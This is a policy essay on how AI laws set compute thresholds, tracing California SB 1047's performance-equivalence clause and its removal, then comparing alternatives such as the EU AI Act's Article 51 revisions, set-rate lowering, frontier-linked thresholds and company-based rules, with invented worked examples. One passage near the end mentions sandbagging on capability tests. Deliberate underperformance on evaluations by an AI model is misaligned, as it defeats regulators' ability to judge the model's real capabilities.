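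Read literally, this wording applied the raw threshold only to models trained in 2024. Lawmakers mistakenly left "in 2024" in the first test when they split the definition into two tests in March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in a footnote to its analysis that Wiener had agreed to remove the phrase.

By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a model to meet only one of the two tests to be covered. The first was a raw count above 10^26 operations. The second, the equivalence clause, covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The clause measured performance by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

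Those words supply a reference year, a reference quantity and a performance measure, which together make a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP, with the methods of 2024 as the reference. Applying it would have required judging whether a model did as well as the reference model, but not calculating the model's effective compute.

The clause specified a year but not the training methods, which vary in quality among developers in any year. It was also unclear whether the clause covered distilled models, because it tied expected performance to the quantity of computing power. The developer of a distilled model could argue that the model's performance came from the teacher model's outputs and not from its own modest training run.

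### A developer at a fifth of the threshold

Suppose the April text had become law, and a company planned in 2025 to train a model using 2 × 10^25 operations. This is a fifth of the raw threshold, so the model could be covered only under the equivalence clause. It would reach the reference level if the company's methods were about five times as efficient as those of 2024. The field would take about 19 months to improve that much at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the rate of progress, or seven months at Scher's median estimate.

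The company goes ahead and gets the scores in the middle column. All the figures are invented.

| Benchmark | New model, 2 × 10^25 operations | Reference model, 10^26 operations with 2024 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 63 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 70 |
| Coding | 48 | 55 |
| General knowledge | 82 | 88 |
| Average | 66.75 | 68.25 |

The new model scores higher on two tests and lower on two, and its average is 1.5 points lower. Many people would call that similar. The new model is slightly ahead if coding doesn't count as a test of general performance, but more than three points behind if mathematics doesn't. Under the February text, falling short on one benchmark would not have taken the model outside the law, though falling short on two might have. By April lawmakers had removed that line without adding another rule for mixed results.

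In reality, the company could not have filled in the right-hand column. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The company would have had to extrapolate benchmark scores to about ten times the compute of the largest models it could test. If nobody trained a suitable model before the end of 2024, the company would have no reference model to measure, because a later run of the same size would normally use newer methods.

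Because the duties began before training, the company would also have lacked the figures in the middle column when it needed them, and would have had to compare a forecast of its own model's scores with an estimate of someone else's.

The word "reasonably" gave developers some protection, because a sensible forecast that turned out wrong would not in itself have broken the law. But the state's Attorney General, and then a court, would have decided afterwards whether the forecast had been sensible. According to the Senate committee's summary, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

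A company could also claim an exemption before training by comparing its new model with one that was itself exempt, or with one outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The new model had to be no more capable in general and to score lower on *all* the relevant benchmarks, and the company had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If the new model beat an exempt model only in mathematics, the company could not use that comparison. It would then have to take precautions during training and test the finished model for dangerous capabilities. A company would be excused for an honest mistake if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

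### The argument over the clause

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The coalition was right about this, as the example shows. It also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that lawmakers would have to change them again. That prediction is a better criticism of the raw count than of the equivalence clause, which lawmakers had added to avoid repeatedly changing the number.

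The committee wrote that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would determine which benchmarks counted as common. The February text had partly answered this by naming standard-setting organisations, but the March rewrite removed that wording. Wiener promised to clarify which models the bill covered.

Even an agreed list of tests would have needed replacing as benchmarks saturated, and someone would then have had to run a reference model from 2024 on the new tests.

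According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics also feared that the clause would gradually cover smaller models of similar general capability, even if those models did worse on any given benchmark. It would certainly have covered models that were cheaper to train. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, matching the reference model would take about 5 × 10^24 operations after three years. That much computing would cost about $3.6 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used, and less once chips improve.

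Covering models by equivalent performance mattered most to developers who publish their models' parameters. The bill's April text defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy in the possession of "a person", which could be read to include copies that strangers had downloaded and the developer couldn't switch off. Lawmakers later limited the definition to copies held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, but a growing number of open models would still have come under the law.

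Defenders of the clause saw this growing reach as its purpose. According to the Senate committee, people had warned that a count of operations would soon be insufficient because training was becoming more efficient. The clause would keep the law applying to models powerful enough to cause critical harm.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the exemption dealt with false alarms. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote that a developer whose model was behind the best harmless models only had to point that out. This argument is convincing for a model that is clearly behind, but less so for one with mixed results, because a single higher score was enough to block the comparison.

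The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, with the equivalence clause still in it.

### From "or" to "and"

The California Legislature's text of 5 June, fifteen days later, dropped the clause. The bill now covered a model only if its developer had trained it using more than 10^26 operations and that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would reasonably assess the cost at the time of training, and the dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026. MultiState describes the change as Wiener's response to the worries about smaller models. The drafters overlooked one cross-reference, so the exemption still depended on the benchmarks "relevant under" a definition that no longer mentioned any.

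Mowshowitz objected that a law which had strengthened over time would now weaken, and the arithmetic supports him. On Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same $100 million would buy about 4 × 10^26 after three years. With methods improving at Ho and colleagues' central rate, a model trained on that much would match one trained on about 8 × 10^27 operations with 2024 methods. The equivalence clause would have kept the threshold at 10^26 operations of effective compute, so after three years the new definition would have left uncovered models with up to 80 times that amount.

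Mowshowitz nevertheless hoped that the change would make little difference. He reasoned that the biggest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on each model, and that anyone spending less would be behind them and could have claimed the exemption anyway. This reasoning holds only while the leading models are harmless. If testers found that a leading model could help someone build a weapon, a cheaper model that matched it could no longer have claimed the exemption by comparison. The cost test left out that cheaper model, which the equivalence clause would have covered.

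The Assembly's privacy committee tried to restore some flexibility later in June. It removed the exemption and added a new state body that could revise the compute threshold every year from 2027, in line with technology, research and international standards. The committee reasoned that the threshold should fall if better data and designs one day made a model trained on 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, and should rise if models trained on 10^26 proved harmless, at least to reduce the regulator's workload.

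However, the regulator could not change the cost test, which made its power to lower the compute threshold almost useless. A run of 10^25 operations costs far less than $100 million, so the law would not have covered it whatever compute threshold the regulator chose. The committee acknowledged that lawmakers might have to revise the $100 million figure themselves if 10^26 operations became cheaper and such models proved dangerous.

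The final bill gave the power to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency issued no regulation by January 2027, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force until it did. The cost test remained fixed except for inflation adjustments. The Assembly passed this version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

### The veto and the untested clause

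Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he was concerned about which models it covered. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

Lawmakers had made the bill more open to that objection by removing the equivalence clause, which would have covered small general models that performed as well as large ones. But the clause would have answered the objection only partly, because it relied on tests of general performance, and a dangerous biological model could score poorly on those.

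The Senate's vote shows that a legislature can accept a threshold based on equivalent performance, though senators were voting on a long bill and may have paid little attention to one line of its definitions. The clause's removal is weak evidence that the idea is unworkable, because lawmakers removed it over fears about what it would do, before anyone had tried to apply it. The bill also faced other obstacles. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups still opposed it after the clause was removed, and the governor vetoed a version without the clause.

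Nobody knows how the clause would have worked in practice. No company had to forecast whether its model would match the reference, no official had to choose the benchmarks, and no court decided whether "similar or greater performance" was clear enough to support a penalty of millions of dollars. Courts apply loose standards such as reasonable care, but they usually have earlier cases or an established practice to compare with. Here, even the reference model may not have existed. Lawmakers did not bring the clause back when they passed SB 53 in 2025.

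## Other ways for the law to follow algorithmic progress

A law can respond to better algorithms without anyone measuring a model's effective compute, and a hypothetical example can be used to compare the ways of doing so. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and two years later a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The computing costs about $2 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. The model does about as well on general tests as the best in the world, whose developers have by then used up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a single training run.

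### Revision by officials

The most common approach is to keep a raw compute threshold and let officials change the number. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. It lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of what the Commission should consider. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, which can change a detail of a law without new legislation.

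By early December 2026, the Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold that EU negotiators had agreed on three years earlier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, Bertuzzi (2026) treats the delay as an early sign of how hard it is to keep a law both adaptable and predictable.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the department must check the definition against technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The department can only assess the definition, so changing the threshold would require a new law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold.

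A fixed date for review probably helps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Improvement was more likely when the underlying science was changing, and agencies were more likely to carry out a review if they had a clear interval for it. Article 51(3) sets no review interval. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check the American threshold of 2023 at least every couple of months. Changing a rule that often would be difficult under normal American procedure, but Congress can authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards.

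Officials can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as better defences against hacking. But they are open to pressure from governments that want to protect their own companies, and the only number they can adjust is the threshold. To cover the start-up's model, they would have to lower it below 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover every ordinary model trained with $2 million of computing.

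### Higher or lower

Officials also have to decide which way to move the threshold. If they want to keep covering models with the same capabilities, they should lower it. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years.

If the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day, which is how Heim and Koessler read the AI Act, the threshold should rise. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold that kept pace would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years, more than 1,200 times the other figure. Article 51(3) supports both figures, because its reference to algorithmic improvements suggests lowering the threshold and its reference to the state of the art suggests raising it.

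Heim and Koessler suspect that the phrase about hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation doesn't change what a model trained on 10^25 FLOP can do. It only lets more developers afford to train one. They also criticise the paragraph for leaving out two reasons to revise a threshold: better knowledge of which models are dangerous, and changes in how well society copes with them.

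The growing number of covered models is a practical argument for raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts which imply that about 22 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and that another 48 will pass it during 2028. Algorithmic progress also brings smaller developers under the rules. Heim and Koessler therefore see it as a reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering the same level of capability, but also as a reason to raise it, to spare start-ups and universities.

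Better knowledge of risk is another argument for raising the threshold. The European Commission, as quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explained that the capabilities of models above 10^25 "are not yet well enough understood". A threshold set for that reason should change as people learn more. Heim and Koessler expect it to rise as testing shows that models covered as a precaution don't need to be. But testers might also find that models near the threshold are more dangerous than expected.

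Evidence that a group of models is harmless is a sound reason to raise the threshold, and a better one than a long list of covered developers. A long list is evidence only of cost, and shortening it by raising the threshold leaves the models just as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that society then accepts more risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* offers the option of making the duties lighter for less risky models and giving the regulator more staff.

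A law with two thresholds could satisfy both sides. The lower one would require only registration and would fall as algorithms improved. The upper one would impose the heavier duties and could rise as officials learned which models were safe. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used similar tiers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would have needed a safety plan and a permit.

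### Lowering the threshold at a set rate

A legislature could instead write the fall into the law:

threshold after t years = 10^25 / r^t

Here r is the assumed yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed. The regulator needs only the date and the model's training compute. A company planning a data centre could work out the threshold for 2030, and lobbyists would have fewer decisions to influence.

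Neither the EU nor California has such a rule. Heim and Koessler discuss thresholds that move automatically, but their examples follow the largest training run. The closest precedent is in SB 1047, which would have raised its $100 million cost threshold with inflation. Statisticians measure inflation after it happens, whereas a yearly factor fixed in a statute is a forecast.

Published rates of algorithmic progress vary too much to choose r confidently. With Ho and colleagues' central factor of 2.7, the threshold would be about 1.4 × 10^24 after two years, and the law would cover the start-up's model. With 1.8, the low end of their interval, the threshold would be 3.1 × 10^24, and the model would fall just below it. With a factor of 6, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10^23, and the law would cover training runs that cost about $200,000.

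The formula would also keep lowering the threshold even if progress slowed or society learned to cope with the models it covered. An expiry date could limit this problem. For example, the yearly reduction could lapse after two years unless the legislature voted to continue it, but companies would then no longer know in advance what the threshold would be in 2030.

### Following the largest training run

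A threshold can also be a fraction of the compute used for the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes how such a "frontier-connected" threshold might work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator identifies the existing model trained with the most compute. For the next three months, any developer that trains a model with at least a tenth as much compute has extra reporting or transparency duties.

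This approach is attractive because it should keep the workload steady. The median forecast is 14 to 16 covered models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. When the forecasters applied their method to past years, the median for 2021 was 9 but the actual number was 19, so the forecast of a steady count is more credible than the exact figure.

This rule always covers models trained on more compute than any before them, however fast budgets grow. Heim and Koessler consider these the most important models to cover, because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen or predicted.

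A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run doesn't address efficient models, because it rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, almost 17 times what the start-up used. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 2.7-fold a year, the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows nearly elevenfold each year.

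One company can also change other companies' duties by training a larger model. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a rival trains a model on 4 × 10^25, well above the threshold of 5 × 10^24. If the leader then trains a model on 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25, and a new model identical to the rival's first would not be covered, although it would be just as dangerous. Heim and Koessler would let officials override even an automatic threshold, so they could correct a case like this.

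The regulator also has to know how much compute the leader used, which companies often keep secret. Publishing a threshold of exactly one-tenth of that amount would reveal it, so the regulator would have to round the threshold.

### Tests after a compute filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter and capability evaluations to choose the safeguards. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds misguided, because a regulator can use both for different purposes. They expected the EU to do this, with codes of practice sorting models above 10^25 FLOP into lower and higher systemic risk by capability.

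The regulator then needs test results only for the models that pass the filter. Testers can measure skill in biology or hacking directly and don't need to convert the scores into FLOP.

With the filter at 10^25, however, the regulator would not see the start-up's model. A filter at 10^24 would catch it, along with many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts the number of publicly available models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025, while *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 above 10^23. A regulator could easily register 200 models but could not examine them all in depth.

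A low filter would be practical if developers ran a short set of automated benchmarks between registration and full evaluation. The start-up's model would score high and go on to a full evaluation, while most of the other developers would have nothing more to do. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining training compute with the number of users to find the models that would do the most harm if they failed, but nobody knows the number of users before release.

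### Designation on several criteria

To designate a model below 10^25, the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the upper tier. Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Heim and Koessler list:

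- the number of parameters
- the quantity and quality of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not assign weights to these criteria. The start-up's model has few users and took little compute, so the Commission would have to base a designation almost entirely on the model's capabilities. The Commission could cite benchmark results, but the start-up could point to all the other criteria.

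Article 51 may cover the model even without a designation. It puts models in the upper tier if they have high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The compute threshold only creates a presumption, so a model that matches the most advanced ones arguably belongs in the upper tier whatever its training compute. That would make Article 51 similar to the equivalence clause that California dropped, except that the reference would be the best current models rather than those of 2024. A small developer could easily overlook a duty that depends on this reading, and a designation would remove the doubt.

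Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds, but they also warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. This is a strong objection to using the Annex XIII criteria as the main rule, though it is weaker when most developers can rely on a numerical threshold and the Commission uses the criteria only for exceptions.

The larger difficulty is finding the exceptions. Someone has to notice the start-up's model, test it and persuade the Commission to act, probably after the model is released. If the start-up has published the parameters, copies will remain in circulation even after the Commission designates the model. The Commission also wasn't planning to improve the criteria for systemic risk soon. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 gave those criteria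 a lower priority.

### Rules based on the company

A law can also base its requirements on the developer's size. SB 53 does this in part, by using a revenue test for its heavier duties. Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits from 2028, is also aimed at large developers. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act includes a $100 million test for the cost of a single model's compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, copied New York's compute, cost and distillation criteria.

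Under entity-based regulation, the duties would apply to the company as a whole. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid disputes about what counts as training compute. If a company spent more than a set amount each year on AI research, it would have to manage the risks of everything it built, including distilled models and models for internal use. It could not avoid these duties by combining several models that were each below a compute threshold. The regulator would need the company's accounts, which auditors already check, and would not have to estimate the effect of any new training method.

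Algorithmic progress would then not affect whether the law applied to a large developer. This is a considerable advantage, because large developers are the most likely to train the first model with a new dangerous ability. Security is another reason to regulate the company, because a thief who breaks into its systems may find several models.

But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from SB 53's heavier duties, while a company with large sales of other products would easily meet the revenue threshold. Annual spending on AI research would be more accurate, as long as the law counted affiliated companies together so that a developer could not divide its budget among them to stay under the threshold.

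No such rule would cover the start-up, and this gap in coverage grows as methods improve. California's legislators recognised this in a finding in SB 53, quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the most advanced ones, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

### One model under seven rules

The table applies each rule to the start-up's model and adds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in effective compute for comparison.

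| Rule | What the regulator needs to know | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by officials | The model's training compute, and evidence about algorithms, risks and developers | Only if officials have lowered the threshold below 3 × 10^24 |
| Lowering at a set rate | The date and the model's training compute | Yes at 2.7-fold a year, narrowly no at 1.8-fold |
| A tenth of the largest run | The training compute of this model and of the largest one | No, because the threshold is 5 × 10^25 |
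| Compute filter, then tests | Training compute, then test results for the models above the filter | Not with a filter at 10^25; with one at 10^24, tests decide its safeguards |
| Designation on several criteria | Enough about its capabilities and reach to justify a decision | Yes, if the Commission notices it and decides to act |
| Company revenue or spending | The company's accounts or computing bills | No, because the company is too small |
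| Effective compute above 10^25 | Scores for this model and a reference model | Yes, if somebody tests it |

An effective-compute threshold would most clearly cover the start-up's model, but it shares a weakness with designation. The start-up has little reason to tell the regulator about its model, and the regulator would not learn of it from a count of operations unless the law required registration at a low level of compute. Once the law requires that, the regulator can also identify the model with ordinary benchmarks and capability evaluations, and doesn't have to defend a figure in effective FLOP.

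### Effective compute as evidence

Some experts have proposed using effective compute so that thresholds would not need revising at all. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a 2023 letter in which Sarah Bauerle Danzman and colleagues advised the US Treasury on its rule for investments in Chinese AI. They suggested a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of "2022-level effective compute", where 2022 works like the base year in a price index, but the Treasury chose to count raw FLOP.

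Officials could use effective compute as evidence when they revise a threshold set in raw compute. The lack of an agreed method and the possibility of new protective measures would then matter much less, because officials could weigh several estimates against whatever else they know.

Suppose a regulator owns a reference model trained on 10^25 FLOP using methods from the year the law began. Two years later, it gives the same tests to 30 newer models whose training compute it knows from registration. Twelve of them do at least as well as the reference model, and the five most efficient of these used 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator has now directly measured how far the original threshold has drifted, without having to extrapolate a scaling curve or estimate an industry-wide rate. It could propose a threshold just below 2 × 10^24 FLOP to cover all twelve, or a higher one if it had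 evidence that the models had become less dangerous.

Testing mistakes would also do less harm. Misreading one model's score might move the proposed threshold a little, but no company would gain or lose duties because of its own score alone. Companies would therefore have less to gain from sandbagging, though a record-setting model could still have a large influence on the threshold. The choice of tests would remain a problem. If newer models needed a fifth of the reference's compute to match it on science questions but half to match it on hacking, officials would have to decide which ability the threshold was for, and they should publish both results.

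The EU could use the same reference model to find candidates for designation. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably add a comparison with a reference model without new legislation. If the start-up's model beat the reference, the scientific panel would have a reason to send an alert, and the Commission could then investigate the model's dangerous abilities directly. A score slightly too high would lead to an inquiry into the start-up's model, whereas under an effective-compute threshold it could bring the full set of duties.
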